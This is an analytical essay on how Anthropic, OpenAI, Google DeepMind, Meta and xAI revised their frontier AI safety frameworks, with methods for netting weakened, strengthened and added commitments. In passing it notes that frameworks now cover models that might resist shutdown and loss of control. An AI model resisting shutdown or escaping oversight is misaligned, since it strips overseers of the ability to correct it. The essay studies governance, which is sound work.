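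In version 3.4, Anthropic made the doubling test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Continued progress must now seem "likely" to accelerate further, whereas before it was enough that it "could".

Suppose that AI would advance by 1 unit a year without AI's help, that the fastest earlier pace was 1.5 units, and that the actual pace is 2.5. This is fast enough under version 3.1, where the threshold is twice the pace without AI's help, or 2. It isn't fast enough under version 3.4, where the threshold is twice the fastest earlier pace, or 3. Anthropic's two promises to delay have the same wording in version 3.4 as in version 3.0, but they now apply to fewer cases. A coder who compared only the passages on pausing would miss this change.

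The versions in between did not change the conditions for a delay, but version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. A model must now be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is probably harder than the earlier requirement of giving significant help to a capable team. The threshold is easier to meet in another respect, because the weapon now needs only the potential to cause harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far greater harm.

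### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced three measures for holding Anthropic accountable. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic must maintain the roadmap and report whether it has met each goal, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It can revise them, though it says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it couldn't meet it.

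The goals vary in difficulty. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Another goal, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it had run from April to September.

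Anthropic keeps an archive of past goals, so outsiders can check each goal's original wording and target date. But Anthropic decides whether it has met a goal. If it misses one, it must discuss the failure in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers test results, protections and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify that risk. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

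Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, such as the new threshold for AI research. Anyone can check that a report has appeared, but its contents are harder to check because Anthropic can redact them. About once a year, an outside reviewer assesses whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but this covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Internal scrutiny has also loosened slightly. Anthropic promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0 of the policy, but promises only comprehensive internal feedback in version 3.4.

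If a report concludes that the risk is high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still decide to go ahead. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small. Anthropic must then also explain the comparison and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Trust could stop a reckless decision, but no level of risk requires them to refuse approval.

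### External review

Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. Since version 3.2, it must also get one when the Trust asks. In other cases, it says only that it "will work toward" regular review. The stricter definition of "highly capable" therefore narrowed the review requirement as well as the promises to delay.

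The rules for reviewers are fairly strict. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted version of the report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its conclusions or redactions. But the review can arrive after the board has seen the report, and Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans in response.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a review can achieve. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside group without access to private evidence would have struggled to make that criticism credible.

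Readers still couldn't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

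### The threshold in November 2026

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing, which based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

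Appendix A covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the announcement could have triggered the promises to delay, but they probably still didn't apply. One promise requires Anthropic to be clearly ahead, which it would struggle to show because, as Amodei wrote, leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The other requires strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful.

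On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is much like what Anthropic promised in version 1.0, except that the company presents it as voluntary and will decide for itself when to resume.

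Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. The wait has a fixed length and doesn't depend on what competitors do, so in some ways it is a firmer commitment than anything in Appendix A. But it is an experiment outside the policy, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for legislation.

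### How hard the commitment was at each stage

The table applies the marks of a hard commitment to the promise to pause and to the newer instruments.

| Commitment | Trigger | Action | Anthropic's discretion | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, version 1.0 | Safety procedures fall behind | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Moderate: it judges its own compliance | Releases, but not training |
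| Pause, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Required safeguards are not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal or deletion; a pause in pretraining if security is behind | Large: two executives approve interim measures | Releases, but not training |
| Delay, version 3.0 | A highly capable model, plus clear or strong evidence about competitors | Delay development and deployment | Very large: it judges the model, the risk and its competitors | Very little |
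| Delay, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | The same, with a stricter threshold since July 2026 | The same; "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Very large | Very little |
| Roadmap | A goal's target date | Report whether it met the goal | Large: it sets, revises and grades the goals | Wording and dates |
| Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Publish an assessment | Small on timing, large on what to do about the risk | Publication and the unredacted parts |
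| External review | A highly capable model and heavy redactions, or the Trust's request | Share the report and ask for public comment | Moderate: it proposes the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them | The published review |

Anthropic first added interim measures that would come before a pause, then made its promise to pause depend on competitors. It still promises to delay, not just to hold a review, so the claim that a hard commitment turned into process language is only partly right. The promise was also never fully hard, because Anthropic always judged whether it had met its own conditions.

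But procedural requirements have replaced much of the commitment to pause. If a less careful competitor is close behind, Anthropic has committed to publish a report on the risk, but not to stop. The reporting duties are easier to check than the old commitment to pause, and METR's review shows that they can lead to public disagreement, but they don't determine what happens to a dangerous model.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, so the 2026 rewrite was less of a reversal than it looks, but it did change the default. Under those versions, safeguards stayed in force unless Anthropic invoked the exception and acknowledged the danger. Since version 3.0, Anthropic still has to acknowledge the danger, but it can carry on unless it finds enough evidence about its competitors to trigger a delay.

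## Release conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also loosened conditions for releasing or developing dangerous models, though each of their revisions tightened some parts and loosened others. They loosened conditions in four ways: removing a number from a condition, giving themselves more discretion, making a requirement depend on competitors, and replacing a ban with a duty to reduce the risk. The examples in this section illustrate how developers weaken promises, but they are among the best-known cases of loosening and can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

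### OpenAI's deployment rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards, and release depended on the later score: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release.

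Both versions of OpenAI's framework allow the release of a dangerous model only once its protections are good enough. The beta counts restricting a model to trusted users as a possible protection. OpenAI's leadership has the final say under both versions, unless the board overrules it.

The main difference is how OpenAI decides that the protection is good enough. Under the beta, it repeated its tests on the protected model, and the risk had to fall to a level that the framework defined. Under version 2, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. OpenAI calls the old method "flawed", with some reason, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could score low on a test of dangerous abilities even if a determined user could get past the refusals. The new method may therefore be better, but it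 replaces a defined threshold with a standard that OpenAI interprets itself.

OpenAI also dropped the beta's numerical trigger for testing, which required new tests whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Version 2 instead covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, and other deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

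A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from one below the High threshold by distillation (training another model to imitate it), fine-tuning or quantisation (storing its weights less precisely to save computing power). These models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe they are significantly more capable. Zhu codes this as a weakening that OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention. The exemption is sensible for most distilled and quantised models, which are usually no more capable than the original. Fine-tuning is riskier because it can add abilities that OpenAI might not notice without testing.

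OpenAI also gave itself more discretion over outside scrutiny. Under the beta, independent auditors would check OpenAI's evaluations, although OpenAI decided how often. Under version 2, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

But OpenAI made one of its most important thresholds easier to reach. In the 2023 beta, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In version 2, from 2025, it needs to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Both versions have an alternative test, based on carrying out novel attacks from start to finish.) When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it said the model could find and exploit flaws across "many well-protected systems". That closely fits version 2's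 wording but might not have met the beta's. The revision may therefore have brought Astra under OpenAI's strictest rules, whereas the beta would have left it at High.

OpenAI also kept a rule requiring it to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. The trigger and the required action are clear, but OpenAI decides which safeguards and controls to specify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, finds that the framework keeps the old structure of thresholds and responses but isn't much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models.

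That response became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Persuasion leaves one OpenAI document and returns in another

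OpenAI's beta framework treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk. If a model could persuade people as effectively as someone able to sway a whole country, OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. Version 2 removed persuasion because OpenAI no longer thought it fitted the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through usage policies, rules for model behaviour and investigations of misuse.

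A similar risk reappeared in May 2026 in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's separate document on legal requirements. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Anyone who read only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI had no catastrophic-risk policy on manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's research threshold

Zhu quotes two versions of a Google DeepMind threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model crosses it if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

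The other two edits may matter more than the loss of "2x", the most obvious change, because that figure was only an example. "Historical rates" could include the faster progress of recent years, which would make the threshold harder to reach. Because Google also removed "can", a model that is able to accelerate research does not cross the threshold until someone has used it to do so, which is late for a danger that could grow quickly.

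OpenAI and Meta both use numbers to define faster AI progress, though Google could argue that nobody can measure the pace precisely enough for "2x" to mean much. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold on self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, uses the same phrase as Google's version 3.0, "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but adds a measurable test in a footnote. Meta looks for a model that reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, in several fields and on at least two recent benchmarks in each.

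Version 3.0 also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), the threshold concerns models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations. Google also extended its reviews to models that might resist being shut down. iTnews reports in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* that Google will tell government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

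Google's next revision, version 3.1, is the clearest case of tightening among the four developers. It raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. The new standard is Security Level 2 on RAND's scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its own standard on insiders eleven months earlier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, names the higher security standard and the new "tracked capability levels" as the main improvements. It also finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

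### Meta's ban on high-risk releases

Meta changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta lists both changes in those words in its changelog, which is more candid than most developers' accounts of what they loosened.

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it appears from the labels. Under version 1.1, Meta was already supposed to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and could release a model once it had done so. Under version 2, it can deploy a high-risk model only if tested mitigations bring the risk down to moderate or lower. For chemical and biological risks, it also needs "strong additional evidence" that these mitigations can withstand attacks. A model that can't meet the condition stays unreleased under either version, but the default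 has changed from holding the model back to releasing it with protection.

Meta loosened the rule for critical-risk models more. Its table of thresholds now lets development continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. A later passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter, but a manager who wanted to continue development could cite the table instead.

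At the same time, Meta made the critical threshold easier to reach. Version 1.1 reserved it for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which means being the essential controlling factor. Under version 2, it is enough that continued development could "substantially contribute" to one, which means being a material factor. Suppose a model could give attackers one important part of a plan that they could also get elsewhere with more effort. The old rule about stopping wouldn't apply, because the model wouldn't uniquely enable the attack. Under version 2, the model could be critical if the danger might arise during development, and Meta would have to control the risk before continuing, which is a milder requirement than stopping.

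Meta also added numerical thresholds, including one that is close to a hard commitment. In one set of simple hacking challenges, a model gets ten attempts at each task. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and won't go ahead with the planned deployment before running harder tests.

For biological weapons, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous questions, but only 40% of the time when testers use known methods of attack. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the attacks. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more dangerous models.

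Many of the 57 additions concern what Meta tests and publishes. Meta added loss of control as a risk area, which covers cases where it can no longer evaluate a model properly before release or monitor it in use. It now promises a report with each open or closed release of a frontier model, a public description of how its models should behave, and tests of whether they behave that way. It also names the executives responsible and promises to protect employees who report violations.

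The revised scope covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as well as models likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a dangerous area. This largely reverses Meta's unannounced narrowing of the scope in March 2025. Meta describes the new framework as "more rigorous", which is fair for testing and reporting, but less so for how the framework treats the most dangerous models.

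### xAI's honesty limit

In December 2025, xAI's condition for deployment was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of model honesty. In June 2026, xAI replaced this numerical threshold with criteria for judging whether each risk, and the overall risk, is "acceptable", with a "margin of security". The change gave xAI more discretion, and Zhu codes it as a weakening.

The old limit was a poor safeguard, though. A model could be dishonest in 49 of 100 test cases and still pass. The limit also covered only honesty, so a truthful model that was good at helping people make weapons could pass too. The new criteria apply to every risk xAI identifies. Their wording may come from European regulation, since OpenAI's governance framework, written partly for the EU's Code of Practice, also has a section on accepting "systemic risk".

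Still, xAI could have kept its MASK limit and added others. In December it said it planned to set more thresholds using other benchmarks. Meta had introduced a minimum MASK score of 40% as an example criterion two months before xAI dropped its limit, so at least one competitor still found the test useful. Outsiders could have run MASK on a released xAI model and compared the result with the limit, but they have no similar way to check whether xAI was right to call a risk acceptable.

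### Clauses about competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted the statement in OpenAI's announcement that "we may adjust our requirements". Under the next sentence of the announcement, OpenAI can do so only if it rigorously confirms that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

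These conditions could still allow a large drop in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 10%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had barely changed, it could lower its own figure to 20% and still be more protective than the competitor. Two companies couldn't use the clause to undercut each other repeatedly, because neither could go below the other, but every careful developer could still settle just above the least careful one.

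Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. OpenAI does not commit to publicly acknowledging that part of the review.

Google DeepMind added a similar consideration in version 3.0 of its framework. According to Zhu, the company can now consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it, which version 2.0 did not provide for. Google also argued that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them.

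Anthropic had added its own exception in October 2024, so three leading developers added provisions of this kind within a year. This is nearly the opposite of a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's promises, though the three may have reached the same idea independently because they face the same competition. Better practices have also spread. In footnotes to version 2, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But these are mostly procedures, not limits on what a company can release.

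Meta is the main counterexample. Version 2 of its framework has no clause that lets it lower its safeguards because of a competitor. Several of its cybersecurity scenarios compare a model with what attackers could do "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a reckless release by another company wouldn't make Meta's model look safer. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons similarly compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This keeps the threshold fixed as other models improve, but OpenAI could still use its competitor clause to lower the safeguards that the threshold triggers.

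### Which developers made which changes

The table sorts the changes described above. The Google column covers the revision from version 2.0 to 3.0, except in the last row.

| Kind of change | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost number | Twofold compute trigger for tests | "2x" and the 2020–2024 baseline | None among these changes; it added several | 50% limit on dishonesty |
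| Added discretion | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Safety cases "may be updated" | Development can continue at "acceptable" risk | xAI decides which risks are "acceptable" |
| Condition on competitors | Yes, with published conditions | Yes | No | Not in this change |
| Ban turned into a duty to mitigate | Partly; the beta already allowed release after mitigation | Not in these changes | Yes, most clearly for critical risk | Not in this change |
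| Strongest tightening | Easier-to-reach Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Stronger security standard in version 3.1 | Lower trigger for critical risk and new numerical tests | Criteria that cover every identified risk |

All four developers gave themselves more discretion, which is the only form of loosening they share. Meta added numbers, while xAI and Google removed them. The table therefore only partly supports the claim that hard commitments have become descriptions of process. OpenAI and Meta still promise to reduce the risk before they release a dangerous model, which commits them to more than a review. But they now have more say over when they have reduced it enough, and readers have fewer fixed criteria for checking that judgement.

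## Combining opposite changes into one verdict

In its 2026 revision, Meta weakened or removed 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. One reader could call this a loosening, because Meta no longer has to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold. Another could call it roughly neutral, because Meta strengthened about as many existing commitments as it weakened or removed. A third could call it a large tightening because of the additions. All three could accept how Zhu coded every change and still disagree about netting, the step that combines changes in different directions into one verdict. Netting needs a rule for how much of one kind of change makes up for another, and a list of changes doesn't include that rule. Climate researchers can convert different pledges into tonnes of emissions, but safety frameworks have no common unit.

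### Ignoring additions or counting them

In the formulas that follow, W is the number of commitments that a developer weakened, removed or relocated in a revision, S is the number it strengthened and A is the number it added. The simplest rule is the weakening share:

weakening share = W / (W + S)

A share above 50% means that losses outnumber gains, as they do in nine of the twelve revisions Zhu traced. But the share leaves out additions, so a developer that slightly weakened one old promise and added fifty strong new ones would score 100%.

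Another rule treats every addition as a full gain:

balance = (S + A − W) / (S + A + W)

The balance runs from −1, when every change is a loss, to +1, when every change is a gain. *Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2011) did nearly the same thing with clean-air laws in 24 countries. It subtracted the number of policy cuts from the number of expansions. The researchers chose not to measure the size of each change, partly because the level of a tax is hard to compare with the level of an emission standard.

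The balances and break-even weights in this table are new calculations based on Zhu's counts, not figures Zhu published. The break-even weight is the weight an addition would need for gains and losses to cancel.

| Revision | Weakening share | Balance | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | −0.19 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | −0.30 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 94% | −0.43 | 2.8 |
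| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | −0.06 | 1.25 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | +0.56 | Below zero |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 46% | +0.73 | Below zero |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 69% | +0.14 | 0.6 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | +0.08 | 0.8 |
| xAI 10 Feb to 20 Feb 2025 | 100% | −1.00 | None |
| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | 63% | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | 25% | +0.78 | Below zero |
| xAI Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 71% | −0.09 | 1.4 |
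| All twelve | 75% | +0.04 | 0.9 |

(For Google DeepMind's version 3.0, the balance and break-even weight use seven strengthened commitments. With six, the other figure in Zhu's tables, they would be −0.10 and 1.4.)

Counting additions reduces the number of looser revisions from nine to six. Of the other six, five come out tighter and xAI's August 2025 revision is a tie. Across all twelve revisions, there are 230 losses and about 250 gains. Microsoft and Naver both switch from looser to tighter, although Naver's switch means little, since only a summary of its older framework is public.

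The slightly positive total also depends on Meta, which made a third of all the additions. Without Meta there are 219 losses and 180 gains, and the balance falls to −0.10.

Treating an addition as a full gain isn't neutral either. Under the codebook, "we may consult outside experts" and "we will not release the model" both count as commitments, so a developer can raise its balance by adding weak promises or by spreading one new procedure over several sentences. But a solid addition could be worth more than a typical loss, because it creates a whole promise, while most losses leave part of the old one in place.

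### The break-even weight

The two rules differ only in the value they assign to an addition. Call that value b, and let a loss or a strengthening count as 1:

net change = S + bA − W

Setting b to 0 gives the same verdict as the weakening share, and setting it to 1 gives the same verdict as the balance. Instead of choosing between them, a researcher can work out the value of b at which the net change is zero:

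break-even weight = (W − S) / A

In Anthropic's version 3.0, losses exceeded strengthened commitments by 52, and there were 26 additions. Someone who thinks the average addition made up for fewer than two losses should call the revision a loosening, and someone who thinks it made up for more than two should call it a tightening.

Each of OpenAI's additions would have to be worth nearly three losses for its revision to break even, so the case for calling it a loosening is fairly strong. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is a closer call, with a break-even value of 1.25 losses per addition. Microsoft's revision is a loosening only if an addition is worth less than about 0.6 of a loss. Where the break-even value is below zero, the revision is a tightening even if the additions are worth nothing. xAI added nothing between its drafts of February 2025, so the verdict on its revision is the same whatever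 weight additions are given.

The figure for all twelve revisions is 0.9, which is close enough to 1 that the overall direction depends on how good the additions were, which the counts don't measure. The figure rises to 1.3 without Meta and falls to about 0.6 without the mixed changes that count as losses under Zhu's rule.

Break-even weights for small revisions should be read with caution, because one coding decision can change them substantially. If a second coder judged that one of Microsoft's four strengthened commitments had been weakened, Microsoft's break-even weight would rise from 0.63 to 0.88. The method also varies only one value and weights all losses equally.

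### Weighted sums

A weighted sum removes that last restriction by giving each change its own weight:

net change = sum of (weight × direction)

The direction is +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss. Meta's revision shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose two of its 11 losses are the rules on releasing high-risk models and on stopping development of critical-risk ones, and that each of these has a weight of k while every other change has a weight of 1. The revision is then a loosening if k exceeds 2 when additions count for nothing, or 30.5 when they count in full.

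Even a weight of 30.5 means that 31 minor promises would more than make up for losing one of these rules. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indexes, explains that the ratio of two weights in a linear sum is the rate at which one item can substitute for the other. It warns that the weights don't measure importance, even though index publishers usually present them that way. In the data on frameworks, for instance, equal weights give additions outsized influence, because their number ranges from 0 to 57 per revision while the number of strengthened commitments never exceeds 13.

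Multiplying scores instead of adding them still lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, as *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019) points out. For example, a framework that scores 50 for consequences and 32 for disclosure has a geometric mean of 40. If a revision halves the first score and doubles the second, the mean is still 40. Multiplication prevents this offsetting only when a score falls to zero.

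Ideally, the weights would measure how much each commitment is expected to reduce risk, since that is what people care about. This is the probability that the commitment will matter, multiplied by the harm it would then prevent. But estimates of it would be little better than guesses, and two reasonable experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

How often a commitment applies is easier to estimate, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a monthly review of security logs prevents one unit of harm each time, while a rule on pausing applies once in twenty years and prevents 1,000 units. The review applies 240 times as often, but it prevents 12 units of harm a year, while the rule on pausing prevents 50 on average. Naver's 2024 framework included both kinds of commitment. Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. The sixfold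 trigger would seldom have applied, but it covered sudden jumps that a quarterly schedule could catch too late.

Checkability is a better basis for weighting changes, since a company is more likely to keep a promise if outsiders would notice a breach. Used alone, however, it would give paperwork more weight than decisions about training, which outsiders can't see. It makes more sense to use checkability to discount a promise's expected risk reduction. If a promise would prevent 50 units of harm and the developer has a 40% chance of keeping it under pressure, it counts as 20 units.

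### Dominance and central commitments

The dominance rule uses no weights. A revision is tighter only if the developer strengthened or added something and weakened nothing, and looser only if the reverse is true. Anyone who accepts the codes has to accept the verdict. However, the rule gives a verdict on only one of the twelve revisions, the one between xAI's drafts ten days apart, in which xAI changed a single commitment. In each of the other eleven, the developer tightened at least one thing and loosened at least one other. A single trivial weakening prevents a verdict, however much the developer improved everything else.

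Gravey and Jordan (2016) were similarly cautious in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, which examined 47 reforms of 19 European environmental laws that politicians had openly targeted for cuts. They coded each change as +1, 0, −1 or mixed, and did not let an expansion in one dimension offset a cut in another. Sixteen of the 19 laws had something cut, but cuts were less common than expansion or no change.

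This study also provides a rough comparison for the safety frameworks. Cuts made up at most 12% of the results in any of its three main dimensions, whereas losses make up 32% of Zhu's (230 of 709, a total that includes unchanged and new commitments). The coding rules differ, and a legislature can't rewrite a law as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy, so the comparison only suggests that revising rules doesn't always lead to heavy losses.

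A priority rule settles more cases than dominance does. The researcher lists a few central commitments in advance, and if the developer weakens any of them, the revision is a loosening. Other changes count only if none of the central commitments has been weakened.

Scholars of international law have faced a similar problem. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) describes how they disagreed about whether bodies such as the International Court of Justice were highly "legalised", because they gave the most weight to different dimensions. In response, some proposed making legal obligation a necessary condition, so that precise wording or strong institutions couldn't make up for its absence.

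For safety frameworks, the obvious candidates are the conditions under which a developer must withhold a model or stop developing it. Developers loosened such a condition in at least six of the twelve revisions: both Anthropic revisions, OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind's version 3.0, Meta's revision, and xAI's June 2026 revision. Meta's revision has one of the highest balances in the table, but it counts as a loosening if these conditions decide the verdict.

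Under this rule, someone who chooses the central commitments after reading the new version can choose them to get the verdict they want. The rule also lets a minor edit to a central commitment outweigh any number of real improvements. One way to limit this is to require a concrete case in which the old rule would have made the developer stop and the new one would not. Anthropic's version 3.0 meets this requirement, because Anthropic no longer has to delay if a less careful competitor is close behind. The list of central commitments should also include the definitions they rely on. In version 3.4, Anthropic left its promises to delay unchanged but narrowed the class of models they cover.

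### More promises, weaker promises

Reaching one verdict is difficult partly because a framework can grow and become less strict at the same time. Knill and colleagues distinguish policy density, the number of policies and instruments in a field, from policy intensity, which is how strict they are and how widely they apply. The two tend to rise together in a new field but can move in opposite directions in an established one, for example when a treaty forces a government to pass new rules and it eases others to compensate businesses.

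European rules on shipping waste changed in opposite directions between 1984 and 2006. They gained 30 instruments and lost four, according to Gravey and Jordan, but the scope of the instruments that survived from one version to the next shrank more often than it grew. This was true of no other rules in the study.

Governments sometimes deliberately expand one part of a policy while cutting another. Jensen, Knill and colleagues (2014), in *Giving less by doing more?*, examined unemployment policy in 18 countries from 1976 to 2000 and found that new policies and instruments led to cuts in replacement rates, the share of lost wages that benefits cover. They call this "expansionary dismantling". The new measures compensate some of the people who lose out and make the cuts harder to see.

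Safety frameworks show the same combination. In the eight revisions with a public explanation, developers removed or relocated 39 commitments and added 151, so density rose. Among the commitments that stayed, they weakened 148 and strengthened 54, so intensity fell. Reporting these two results separately is far more informative than combining them into a balance near zero. We can't infer a motive from them, since a developer that replaced a few crude promises with many careful ones could produce the same pattern.

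Anthropic's version 3.0 may be an exception. Zhu counted 60 commitments in it when comparing it with version 3.1, whereas version 2.2 had 69. If the two counts divided the text in the same way, Anthropic reduced density as well as intensity, despite its 26 additions.

Measuring the intensity of a change requires recording its size wherever it can be expressed as a number. VoxEU's *IMF's new macroprudential database* describes an International Monetary Fund database that records whether bank regulators in 134 countries tightened or loosened each of 17 instruments. The database also tracks their average limits on how much people can borrow relative to a property's value. Without those limits, a cut in the maximum mortgage from 95% to 90% of a home's value would look the same as a cut from 95% to 60%. Researchers could record testing intervals, compute thresholds and pass marks in the same way,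 keeping each in its own units.

Radaelli and Rangoni describe how the political scientists Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill later extended the concept of intensity to the staff, money and procedures available for carrying out a rule. Comparing texts can't capture this part of intensity, because a developer could halve its testing team without editing its framework.

### Commitments that depend on one another

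All the formulas so far treat commitments as separate items, but many depend on each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. To stop a dangerous model, a framework needs both a test and a response that the test can trigger.

A simple model of such a chain multiplies its parts:

chance of stopping a dangerous model = chance that tests detect the danger × chance that the developer then acts

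Suppose a developer's tests detect 80% of dangerous models and the developer would act on 90% of those findings, giving a 72% chance of stopping a dangerous model. In the next version of the framework, the developer improves the tests so that they detect 95%, but makes action optional and would now act on only 30% of the findings. The chance of stopping a dangerous model falls to 28.5%, a drop of about 60%. A coder would still record one strengthened commitment and one weakened commitment, for a balance of zero.

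If the developer deletes the response entirely, better tests don't increase this chance. They can still help in other ways, such as by giving regulators or the public a reason to object. The value of a new promise to test depends on which consequences remain in the framework, so additions can't have a fixed break-even weight.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite loosened both the trigger for a full assessment and the pause in pretraining, and it removed the commitment to delete a model's weights if security was inadequate. It also introduced Risk Reports, which would have been more valuable if Anthropic had added them to version 2.2 and kept that version's consequences.

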